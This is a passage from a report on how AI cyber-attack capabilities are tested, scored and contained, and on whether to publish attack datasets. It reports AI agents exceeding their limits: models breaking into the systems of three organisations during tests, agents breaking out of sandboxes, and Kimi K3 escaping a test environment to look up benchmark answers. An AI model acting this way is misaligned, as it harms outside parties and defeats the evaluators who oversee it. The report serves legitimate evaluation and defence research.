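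*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) summarises Anthropic's preliminary account of a related problem in its own tests. The instructions described an offline simulation, but the machines had live internet access, and models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access, so such cases appear to be rare. Because the designers had given the models a false description of their situation, the models' mistake is easier to understand and the setup is harder to defend.

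### What AISI changed, and the realism it gave up

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI says it has made three kinds of change and can resume most of its testing.

- Internet access is no longer the default. Staff have to justify it for each test, and network controls limit what agents can reach.
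- Monitoring follows each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its limits, and they check that the instructions are correct and the task is solvable in the intended way.

AISI (2026) later stated that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, advises against relying only on instructions or a model's built-in safeguards, and recommends practising an emergency shutdown. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes an outer boundary that no agent can change, including the agents that help to run the test. If this boundary blocks internet access, the block works even if nobody has guessed what the agent is planning.

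Isolation doesn't fully solve the problem. Slater told Axios that models are getting better at trying to break out of isolated environments, and AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra made similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Still, it is much better to discover this behaviour in a simulation than in a real software project.

Designers can easily restore some of the lost realism by putting tools and documentation inside the range. Both Astra models beat Zero Energy without internet access, starting from a computer that already had standard security software. A weaker model might have needed to look something up, though, so a failure on a closed range is less informative than a success.

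Blocking internet access can improve a test. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents find published solutions to the challenges they were attempting. A real attacker can also search for help, but nobody has published a guide to breaking into a particular company's network.

The greater limitation of a closed range is that it cuts off contact with people and services outside the network. Phishing is among the most common ways into real organisations, and an attacker may also get in through a supplier or a cloud account. Simulated people and services can stand in for these, but they may not behave like the real ones. A closed range is therefore much better for testing what a model can do once it is inside a network than for testing the first break-in.

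The checks on task design are also hard to apply to ranges without a planted route, because these ranges have no intended solution to check. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, and a network whose designers tried to remove every weakness may well look impossible to a model. Such ranges give some of the best evidence about planning, but they need the strictest containment.

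## Scoring the runs and reading the scores

How testers define success can change the result a great deal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in 1 of 10 runs, while the strongest closed models completed it in 6 or 7. So Kimi K3 got about 60% as far but finished only about 15% as often.

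A high score is usually good evidence that a model has an ability, unless the model had already seen the answers. But a model may score low because it refused, ran out of computing budget or had poor tools, so a low score is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

### What each kind of score leaves out

| Score | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal | Share of runs in which the whole attack worked | How far the failed runs got |
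| Steps completed | How far a typical run got | How hard each step was, and whether the attack achieved anything |
| Reliability | How consistently a model repeats a success | Whether it would also succeed on other networks |
| Difficulty-weighted | Success, with more credit for harder tests | Differences between what people and models find hard |
| Time horizon | Length of task a model can usually complete, in human working time | Abilities that the chosen tasks don't need |

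All of these are about whether an attack works, while precision and recall measure how closely a plan matches a threat report.

Whether a run reaches the final goal is the simplest measure and the hardest to dispute. But a model that fails at step 31 in all ten runs gets the same zero as one that fails at step 2 every time, although the first is probably one small improvement away from succeeding.

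Counting steps solves this problem, but it works only on ranges with a known route, and a model that finds a shortcut may lose marks for the steps it skipped. It also gives credit for work that may be worthless to an attacker. The goal of The Last Ones is to steal data from a protected database, and an attacker who completes 25 steps without reaching the database gets none of that data.

A model's measured reliability depends on how many runs the tester requires to succeed. A model that succeeds in 20% of its runs has, over five tries, a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice, and a 0.03% chance of succeeding every time. Requiring only one success, as the Incalmo study did for its headline result, suits an attacker who can try again without consequences. Requiring success every time suits a defender who needs an exercise to work on the scheduled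 day.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as within a model's reach if at least two of five runs solve it, to rule out lucky successes. The paper separately measures how often the model solves the tasks within its reach. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on both measures, with the largest gains on the harder tasks. A single average would not have separated the two kinds of progress.

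### A chain of 32 steps

If an attack has 32 steps and each one succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds about 52% of the time (0.98<sup>32</sup>). At 95% per step, it succeeds about 19% of the time.

| Success per step | Whole chain succeeds | Average steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

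An improvement from 95% to 98% raises the average number of steps by about half, but it nearly triples the share of completed attacks. Reports that score runs by the final goal tend to show sudden jumps in ability where reports that count steps show steady progress. Neither measure is misleading by itself, but a reader who sees only one could badly misjudge how fast models are improving.

On most ranges a run can continue after a mistake, but the calculation assumes that it ends at the first one. If a model with a 95% success rate per step notices each failure and gets one more independent try, its success rate per step rises to 1 − 0.05<sup>2</sup>, or 99.75%, and it completes the whole chain 92% of the time instead of 19%. Alternative routes also help. If a network has two separate routes, each with a 19% chance of success, a model that tries both has a 35% chance of succeeding.

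Retries help much less when the second attempt repeats the cause of the first failure. In the Canadian study that varied who wrote the plan, models often reworded a command but kept the false assumption behind it. In the extreme case, a model always completes 31 of the 32 steps and can never do the other one. Its average success rate across the steps is 97%, but it never finishes, however many times it tries.

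Multiplying a model's scores on short tasks does not give its success rate on a long attack. The true rate may be far higher if the model recovers from mistakes, or far lower if it can't complete one of the steps.

An attacker can also retry without penalty on most test networks, because alerts have no consequences there. On a defended network, the first failure might expose the attacker. Testers could count alerts as well as successes, even on a range where nobody responds to the alerts.

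### What ten or twelve runs can show

GPT-6.2 Astra beat Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. A standard way to express this uncertainty is an exact 95% interval, which is the range of success rates under which the result wouldn't be very surprising. The bottom of the interval is the rate *p* at which 12 successes in 12 runs would happen only 2.5% of the time. Solving *p*<sup>12</sup> = 0.025 gives about 74%.

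| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

The 95% interval for 6 successes in 10 runs is 26% to 88%. A model with a true success rate of 26% would be lucky enough to get six or more successes 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 88% would be unlucky enough to get six or fewer equally often.

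Mythos Preview's change from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10 on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence of improvement. If the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. A score of 0 of 10 is also compatible with a true success rate of nearly a third, which would be alarming if an attacker could try every day.

More runs would narrow the intervals, often at a modest price. To show that a success rate is at least 90%, testers would need about 36 successes in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, those runs would cost about $6,000 in model use.

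The calculation assumes that runs don't affect one another, but in AISI's July test they did. Extra runs on one network also add almost no information about performance on other networks.

### Weighting by difficulty with SOLVE+

One success on a hard network can show more skill than ten on easy ones. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes how to rate a scenario's difficulty before any model attempts it. The designers divide the attack into steps and rate each step on five abilities: gathering information, finding weaknesses, developing exploits, deceiving people and staying hidden. They rate a sixth ability, planning and coordination, once for the whole scenario.

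Each rating normally runs from 0 to 10 and refers to human skill. A newcomer to security research should manage anything below 4, while a score of 9 or more calls for the best researchers. The method combines the five ratings for a step, *c*<sub>1</sub> to *c*<sub>5</sub>, as follows:

Step score = ln(e<sup>*c*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*c*<sub>5</sub></sup> − 4)

Each extra point means roughly 2.7 times as much difficulty, so the highest rating largely determines the result. A step rated 3.0 for developing an exploit, 1.9 for staying hidden, and zero for the other abilities scores 3.2. Subtracting 4 keeps abilities rated zero from adding to the score.

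The same kind of formula combines the *n* step scores, and a fifth of the planning rating goes on top:

Scenario score = planning/5 + ln(e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>*s<sub>n</sub>*</sup> − (*n* − 1))

Irregular tried this on MITRE's ten-step plan for emulating APT29, a Russian state group. The hardest step, moving to a second machine, scored 3.4, so a newcomer should be able to do any single step. The whole scenario scored 5.4, which calls for an experienced researcher. Planning was rated 4.2, so it contributed 0.84 points.

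The formula sensibly rates a whole attack as harder than its hardest step, but it adds up difficulty as if it were effort. Ten steps that each score 3.0 get a combined score of 5.3, the same as one step that scores 5.3. A model that finds all ten steps easy might never manage the single hard one. The total could therefore mislead without the scores for each step, which Irregular recommends publishing alongside it.

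Planning can add at most two points to a scenario's rating, which on this scale is about a sevenfold increase in difficulty. The cap is therefore less restrictive than it looks, and Irregular presents it only as its current best estimate. Using one rating for the whole scenario is a bigger drawback for studying planning, because it doesn't show where in the attack the planning becomes difficult.

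The ratings also rely on judgement, although Irregular describes each level in writing and has colleagues review the scores. The ratings measure difficulty for people. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical screens that most of the professionals handled easily, so a scenario full of such screens would be harder for a model than its rating suggests.

Finally, SOLVE+ leaves out ordinary programming, including most of the work of writing malware. This keeps the scale focused on security skills, but developing tools was among the most common uses of Claude by the accounts Anthropic banned.

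### Time horizons and doubling times

A time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a given chance of success. Task length is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons from a set of self-contained security tasks, in four stages.

1. Experts set a human time for each task. AISI timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.
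2. Each model attempts the tasks.
3. A fitted curve shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses a chosen level, such as 80%.
4. A second curve, through the horizons of the best models at each date, gives the doubling time.

The first curve is usually logistic, as Peters (2025) explains in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. It can take the form 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*a*</sup>), where *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *a* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at one hour and *a* at 1, the model would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon would then be one hour at a 50% success rate but 15 minutes at 80%, so a horizon means little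 without its success rate.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, at the 80% level. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes, which would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the old rate and 94 minutes at the new one.

The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it did not depend on one unusual result. But a curve fitted to past models may not predict the next one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later beat the trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump.

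Errors in the human times affect doubling times less than they affect horizons. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. This may explain why Peters, a software engineer working alone, got a doubling time of about five months despite a much rougher method. Most of Peters's human times were estimates made with AI help, and the others came from the fastest teams in competitions. Peters found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, which is hard to compare with AISI's figures.

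Peters also had each model try each task only once. A small model, o4-mini, outperformed larger ones, which Peters reasonably attributes to chance.

Errors that affect only the long tasks matter more because they distort the curve in the range where the newest models fall. AISI's set had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few human timings for them.

A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can carry out a long attack. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six tasks every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted its budget limit. Yet it completed The Last Ones, a range that would take a person about 20 hours, in only 3 of 10 runs. These results are compatible because the range is longer than any task in the set. But AISI's horizons come entirely from self-contained tasks, which don't require a model to work its way through a network.

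### How much computing a run may use

Most tests limit how many tokens, or small pieces of text, a model can process in a run. A run that reaches the limit usually counts as a failure. AISI points out that a fixed limit affects the longest tasks most, since they need the most tokens. No model it tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, studied the effect in June 2026 using 12 models and seven benchmarks, mostly in fields other than cybersecurity, such as mathematics and programming. For cybersecurity, they reanalysed earlier results from the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens a run, and from The Last Ones, with up to 100 million. When a run grew too long for the model's context, software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

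On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving. The other two had levelled off, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low level and Mythos Preview was already completing most of the steps.

The threshold for "still improving" was low, though. The researchers applied the label to any model gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, judging by the last doubling of the budget. A model that rose from 60% to 61% between 25 and 50 million tokens would easily qualify. The scores were not yet at their ceiling, but a bigger budget might not have raised them much.

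Other results suggest that the gains from a larger budget can be substantial. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found that performance on AISI's two earlier ranges rose by a roughly constant amount each time the budget grew by the same factor. The Decoder reports, in *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, that about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens.

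Results also depend on how testers divide a token budget, so two tests with the same total could give opposite answers. Testers could use 100 million tokens for one long run or for ten runs of 10 million each. McFadyen and colleagues found that many short attempts work much better than one long one for some kinds of question. On The Last Ones, however, the ten short runs would probably all fail, because a complete attack has needed 30 million tokens.

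The same is true of Zero Energy. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there used 73.1 million tokens, while AISI allows 2.5 million per task when it estimates time horizons. With that limit, the median run would have ended about 3% of the way through, and the model would have looked incapable.

AISI chose the low token limit for time horizons to keep results comparable over the years, and says that it understates what models can do. The limit is a fair choice for tracking a trend but would be a bad one for judging danger, because 73.1 million tokens cost only $168, which many attackers could afford.

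The most informative report would give results at several budgets, because small budgets show what an attacker with little money could do and large ones show what a state could do. Newer models also tend to make better use of large budgets, so a comparison at one small budget can miss much of the progress between generations.

Many published results lack the details needed for even a simple comparison. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the five non-security benchmarks in their study and found that 69% gave no token limit and 56% did not report how many times a model tried each task.

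It is also easy to overlook that the model in the cyber tests learned whether it had succeeded and could continue if it hadn't. On difficult academic questions, further attempts added 25 percentage points with such feedback and 9 without it. Nobody made that comparison for the cyber tasks. The feedback is not unreasonable, because attackers often can tell whether they have the file they wanted, but it would have prevented some of ARTEMIS's false claims of success.

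### Weak elicitation and refusals

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through better tools, instructions and budgets. When elicitation is poor, a test measures the testers' work as much as the model. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a network and only Claude Mythos finished, but that a cheap piece of added software then closed the gap between the models.

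Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation seriously understates the risk, and that evaluations should measure the whole system of model, scaffold and tools. The firm works for the US military and calls for faster development of AI for both attack and defence, so it has an interest in the risk looking large. But the Incalmo and PentestGPT v2 results support its conclusion about scaffolds, so a ranking of models tested without scaffolds may only show which ones need the least help from them.

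Refusals can distort a ranking even more. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) put 1,849 requests for help with cyber misuse to six models. The most permissive, an open-weight model, gave a harmful and usable answer to 44% of them. The two least permissive did so less than 1% of the time. These were single requests, another model graded the answers, and the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. Still, differences this large could easily outweigh differences in skill if testers left the safeguards on and counted every refusal as a failure.

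Suppose a model has 20 runs, refuses in 8 and succeeds in 6 of the other 12. Its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the testers leave them out. The first figure describes the product a user gets. The second is closer to the model's ability, but it is too low if the model refuses mostly when an attack is going well, and too high if it refuses mostly on the hardest networks. Switching the safeguards off avoids this problem, but usually only the developer can arrange that.

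A refusal is also a failure for some purposes. Oathout and colleagues penalize a model for refusing a legitimate request. An emulation team with permission to attack its own network can't use a model that stops halfway, however capable it is.

### Known answers and exhausted tests

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test or its solution, and it raises scores. Peters considers it almost certain that many of the public tasks in the 2025 study were in the models' training data. Some models also searched the web for published solutions during the test until Peters restricted their access. Peters cites research in which contamination raised scores by up to 14 percentage points on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others.

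Saturation is a different problem, in which models do so well that a test no longer distinguishes between them. AISI's set of self-contained tasks reached this point with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Without the token limit, the models' success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon, so the measure now depends on a limit that reduces their performance.

The two problems can be hard to separate. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from weaknesses discovered in the previous three months. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the new weaknesses may also be harder, and OpenAI wanted a test that could distinguish between strong models. To check, evaluators could run an older model, trained before either set of weaknesses became public, on both versions. If its score also fell sharply, difficulty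 would explain much of the gap.

Even if memory explains most of the 100% result, it still has some value, because many organisations are slow to install security updates and an attacker who can exploit every well-known weakness is dangerous. The lower figure is a better guide to how a model would handle something new, which is closer to what planning on an unfamiliar network requires.

### What a report of results should state

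Eight facts let a reader interpret a score. AISI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy, as Constantin and Zorz report it, covers nearly all of them well.

| Fact | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Model version | Pre-release version, tested 10–13 November 2026 |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards off |
| Scaffold | AISI warns that a better one could improve the results |
| Budget | Median use of 73.1 million tokens, 15.4 hours and $168 |
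| Runs | 12, all finished |
| Starting information | The goal and a computer with standard security tools, but no login details |
| Human help | None during the runs |
| Range faults | A network mistake that eased access, and a Windows protection switched off |

Reports should give the exact model version, because Mythos Preview's results changed while its name stayed the same. They should also list any runs the testers excluded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its scored runs, but a fault in the test equipment stopped a twelfth. Counting that run as a failure would reduce the lower end of the 95% interval for its success rate from 72% to 62%. AISI was right to exclude the run because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but readers can judge that decision only because AISI disclosed it.

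For a comparison with a specialised system, the facts that have to match depend on the question.

| Question | What has to be the same | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which product works better? | Network and its faults, goal, starting information, number of runs, total cost | Model, safeguards and scaffold |
| Does the specialised software help the model? | All of the above, plus the model version and safeguards | Only the scaffold |
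| Which one plans better? | All of the above, plus the available actions and the means of carrying them out | Only the part that chooses the actions |

The main Incalmo experiment answers the second question fairly well, because both systems used Claude Sonnet 4 on the same networks. It can't answer the third, because Incalmo's software also carried out the actions. The test of AURORA's chains against model-written plans doesn't adequately answer even the first question, because only one side could repair its failed steps.

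A system without a language model, such as Caldera, never refuses an order, so comparing it with a released model partly measures the effect of the model's safeguards. A defender choosing between products should include that effect in the comparison, but a researcher asking which system plans better should exclude it.

Token limits can't make such a comparison fair either, because a symbolic planner uses no tokens. Money and time are better common measures, provided they include human work. Bounty Hunter and AURORA both relied on preparation by experts, while a general model given only a goal has had none. A report should therefore state how many hours people spent preparing each system and whether they already knew the test network.

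## Arguments for and against publishing attack datasets

Wang and colleagues have published AURORA's code and 250 attack chains, about 15 times as many as in the leading expert-written collection. Other researchers can use these files to test defences, but an attacker could also use them to save some work.

Recordings of emulated attacks are useful for testing defences and usually carry little risk, so the case for publishing them is strong. The case is less clear for attacks that anyone can run, which are more useful to both defenders and attackers. Nobody appears to have measured which side gains more.

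### What AURORA's developers released

Each of AURORA's attack chains comes as a script that carries out the whole attack on a suitable test network. The script includes instructions for every step, so the user doesn't have to work out how to operate each tool.

Wang and colleagues defend the release by saying that AURORA draws on existing tools and published reports and adds no exploits for previously unknown weaknesses. This is a good defence of publishing the individual actions, because attackers could already find them and companies could already prepare for them.

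The fact that the individual actions are already public is a weaker defence for publishing the chains that connect them. Wang and colleagues write that expert-made chains take "immense manual effort and deep domain expertise", and that MITRE produced only 17 in eight years. If connecting public actions is that hard, a finished chain must contain something that its public parts don't. In the example of the locked study, anyone may know that there is a key in the kitchen and a lock on the study door, but a written route through the house still saves some thought.

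One of the paper's case studies shows how much the assembly can add. The developers knew only a few isolated techniques used by Silver Fox, a hacking group active since 2024, and these were not enough to emulate an attack. They obtained three of the group's steps with the help of a red team, security specialists who attack organisations with permission. AURORA then added nine steps of its own to make a complete attack. Because the red team was involved, this chain may not have come entirely from public sources.

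### How much a finished chain would help an attacker

A skilled attacker would probably gain little, because they can already connect the steps. The chains also depend on a known network, and even on that network about 40% of the steps failed in Choi and colleagues' test.

Withholding only the chains would not have achieved much either, because anyone with the code could cheaply make more. Labelling an attack action costs about $0.029 in model use and analysing a threat report about $0.065, so the model use for all 5,555 actions and 250 reports would cost less than $180. Designing the framework took more work, so a developer worried about misuse would have to consider whether to release the code as well as the chains.

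The people most likely to benefit from a published attack dataset can run and adjust a script but can't plan an attack. AI agents can now help them plan. In RAND's research, Claude Code could solve the challenges from simple instructions, and unlike a fixed script, an agent can adapt to the network it finds. A collection of scripts therefore adds less for these attackers as agents improve. It could still help someone with a weaker model, which might use the attack chains as worked examples.

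### Testing detectors on old attacks

The main argument for publishing is that researchers lack good attacks to test their defences against. Wang and colleagues reviewed recent papers on intrusion detectors and found that most relied on the same few datasets, often with outdated attacks. In *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Cai, Wang and colleagues add that the normal activity in one widely used set of recordings is scripted and repetitive. An attack may therefore be much easier to spot in those recordings than in a real office.

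AURORA's developers used their own attacks to test three detectors, NoDoze, ProvDetector and Flash. Each detector builds a graph from a computer's logs, showing for example which program opened which file, and looks for unusual patterns. They measured how many of the programs, files and other traces involved in an attack each detector found, and its false positive rate, which is the share of harmless items it flagged.

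| | April 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 250 |
| Normal activity for training | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| NoDoze, attack traces found | 49 of 63 (78%) | Below 48% |
| ProvDetector, attack traces found | 6 of 63 (10%) | 48% |
| Flash, attack traces found | 20 of 63 (32%) | Lowest of the three |
| NoDoze, false positive rate | 3.39% | 2.35% |
| ProvDetector, false positive rate | 0.67% | 1.72% |
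| Flash, false positive rate | 0.16% | 0.06% |

ProvDetector went from last place in 2025 to first in 2026, though its lead over NoDoze was not statistically significant. A company that had chosen a detector from the 2025 results would have rejected one of the two that did best the next year.

Several things changed between the tests, so nobody can say which of them reversed the detectors' order. The 2026 attacks took about nine minutes to run instead of two, and the detectors had more normal activity to learn from. Wang and colleagues also noted in 2025 that ProvDetector needed further tuning. If they tuned it before the second test, that alone could explain much of its improvement.

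They explain the missed attacks in 2026 by noting that ProvDetector examines only a fixed number of the rarest paths through the graph, and a long attack has more paths than that. This may be why it missed about half of the traces, but it can't explain why it did so much better in 2026, when the attacks were longer.

The larger number of attacks also makes the 2026 result look more certain than it is. The 95% interval for ProvDetector's detection rate runs from 30% to 60%, about as wide as one would expect from 40 independent attacks. The 250 chains probably share many tools and steps, so they provide much less evidence than 250 independent attacks would.

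Ranking detectors by how many attacks they find is also a poor way to choose one. On 100,000 harmless items, ProvDetector would raise about 1,720 false alarms at its 2026 rate and Flash about 60. Flash might be more useful to a small security team, even though it finds fewer attacks, because the team would have time to check its alarms.

### Whether new attacks are what expose the weakness

Wang and colleagues report that the detectors did much worse on AURORA's attacks than on older datasets, and think this is probably because AURORA's attacks are more sophisticated. In February 2026, Cai and colleagues, who include some of AURORA's developers, published results that cast some doubt on this.

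They made two recordings on the same system with the same normal activity and ran a different AURORA chain in each. They then tried eight detectors with default settings.

| Detector | First recording: traces found, out of 20 | First recording: false alarms | Second recording: traces found, out of 44 | Second recording: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 20 | 88,235 | 44 | 13,202 |
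| MAGIC | 20 | 24,843 | 42 | 2,074 |
| Flash | 11 | 55,080 | 15 | 5,632 |
| NodLink | 1 | 9,219 | 13 | 1,306 |
| Orthrus | 0 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Kairos, R-CAID and Velox | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These results are too poor for practical use. ThreaTrace found every trace in the first recording but raised more than 4,000 false alarms for each one, and three detectors raised no alerts. Orthrus was the only detector whose alerts a person could easily have checked, but it missed most of the attack.

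However, Cai and colleagues say the pattern closely matches earlier results on older datasets. A detector can score well when it only has to flag roughly the right period or machine, but very badly when it has to identify the exact program or file. The low scores may therefore come more from strict scoring than from new attacks.

The two papers used different detectors and methods, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Running the same detectors on old and new attacks, with the same settings and scoring, would show how much the age of the attacks matters. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that default settings and too little variety in normal activity may have caused many of the false alarms.

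Both studies show that attack datasets can reveal weaknesses in detectors, but not that publishing the datasets makes real networks safer. To show that, researchers would have to improve a detector with the data and then find that it catches more real intruders.

Better labels could make the datasets more useful for this. Cai and colleagues propose giving more credit for catching an attack early, when defenders can still limit the damage. Suppose an attack leaves four traces, at the start and a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, weighted 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. A detector that finds only the first two traces gets 1.75/2.5, or 70%, while one that finds only the last two gets 30%. Ordinary recall would be 50% for both.

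They also propose measuring how many ATT&CK techniques a detector catches reliably, so that it can't score well by catching only a few common ones. They have not yet tested detectors with either measure. Both measures need a dataset that records when each trace appeared and which technique produced it. Emulation is well suited to producing such a dataset because the researchers know what they ran.

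### Recordings compared with attacks that run

Recent releases differ in whether they offer recordings of what an attack did to one system or working attacks that other people can repeat on their own systems.

*AVIATOR* (Liu, 2025) describes logs recorded during attacks based on MITRE's emulation plans. MITRE has published nearly a dozen of these plans but no datasets, so Liu carried them out and recorded the logs, adding an industrial control system and attack steps against it. The release includes tools and settings for collecting more logs. Liu considers the attacks more complex and authentic than those in existing datasets. This is plausible because MITRE's experts based the plans on real campaigns, but it is the developer's own judgement.

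In *GridStratLLM*, Kellerer and Hagenmeyer (2026) had language models plan attacks on a test version of a power network with three small renewable plants. Their 24 hours and 11 minutes of recordings contain 436 attacks, 212 of which used several attacking programs in coordination. They intend the recordings for training detectors to recognise such attacks, and they also published the software that plans and runs the attacks.

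| Release | Contents | Main purpose | Can others run the attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA | 250 attack chains and code | Testing defences | Yes |
| AVIATOR | Logs and logging tools | Testing detection and investigation | Not from the logs, but MITRE's plans are public |
| Cai and colleagues' recordings | Two labelled attacks | Testing detectors | Not from the recordings, but AURORA's chains are public |
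| GridStratLLM | Network recordings and attack software | Training detectors | Yes, with a suitable network |

Recordings are better than working attacks for comparing detectors, because every detector processes exactly the same events. They also spare other researchers the work of building a network. The best argument for releasing working attacks is that a recording can't show whether a company's own systems would have detected the attack. It also can't show whether a security product would have stopped it, because a recorded attack continues whatever the defender does.

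A recording can also contain more than its publisher intended. Cai and colleagues record the text of the commands that started each program. Detectors may need this text, but it also reveals some of what the attacker typed. Removing it would make a recording safer but less useful. In this case removal would protect almost nothing, because the chains are already public, but it would matter for an unpublished attack.

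GridStratLLM gives the strongest reason to publish recordings in its test of two monitoring products. The commercial product detected an average of 33.1% of the attackers' connections. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer report the same average for the free product, Zeek, but their detailed results give about 30.4%. Each recording contained only 15 to 27 attacker connections, so the small difference between the products matters less than how many connections both missed.

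Publishing GridStratLLM's attack software is harder to justify. Kellerer and Hagenmeyer warn that language models let people without expert knowledge coordinate large attacks on power grids. If they are right, the software could help such people. But their experiment gives the warning limited support, because they supplied expert knowledge of the network and assumed that the attacker was already inside it. An attacker would still need that knowledge and access, so the release is less dangerous than the warning implies.

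### Attack data in a model's training

A published dataset can also end up in a language model's training data and might teach the model to attack. To reduce this risk, Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's results on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

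| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. The score would otherwise have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next, and the removal took away only about a sixth of that gain. Most of the improvement probably came from training that wasn't specifically about attacks, such as programming.

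Because removing a whole category of material had such a limited effect, a single dataset of 250 chains seems unlikely to make much difference to a large model's general hacking ability. The result is weaker evidence about planning, because Moonshot tested whether the model could exploit flaws, while AURORA's chains show how to connect steps after a break-in. Training a smaller model specifically on the chains might also have a larger effect than including them among trillions of words of other text.

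Filtering also depends on every developer choosing to do it. DeepSeek's model outscored the released Kimi model on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who wants an open-weight model has another option. People can also train a downloaded model further, so they could use public attack data to restore some of what Moonshot removed. Publishing such data makes this a little easier.

Publication can also spoil tests, because models may train on the answers. Incalmo's developers expected this to happen once they released their test networks, and suggested keeping some tests private and changing the public ones over time. A model may also search for the answers during a test. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August 2026 and looked for a benchmark's answers online.

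Recordings with full command text can also leak answers. This does less harm to a dataset for testing detectors than to a benchmark that tests how well models attack, because knowing how an attack works doesn't help an attacker hide it from every detector. Researchers who want to use the same network for both purposes should publish recordings of some attacks and withhold others.

### Reasons for release that go out of date

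Researchers who publish attack software have often argued that attackers would gain little from it because other obstacles remain. Even if this is true at publication, it may no longer be true two years later, when nobody can withdraw the files.

*LLMs as Hackers* (2023) is an early example of a paper released with its benchmarks, prototypes and logs so that defenders could prepare. Its ethics statement argues that secrecy would not contain the threat because criminals were already using language models. It adds that models people could run on their own computers were not yet good enough for the attacks in the study, while the better commercial models were expensive and had filters, though people could get around these. The point about criminals has held up well, but the one about local models is out of date because anyone can now download far more capable ones.

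Incalmo's developers relied on a similar obstacle when they released their system and test networks. They told model companies about the work beforehand so that the companies could add safeguards. Only closed models had achieved meaningful results in their tests, so these companies controlled the models an attacker would have needed. Attackers now depend much less on closed models. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks in the joint UK and US tests, and anyone with the hardware can run the model privately. Nobody has published a test of Kimi K3 with Incalmo, but its results on other networks suggest that it would do better than the open models of 2025.

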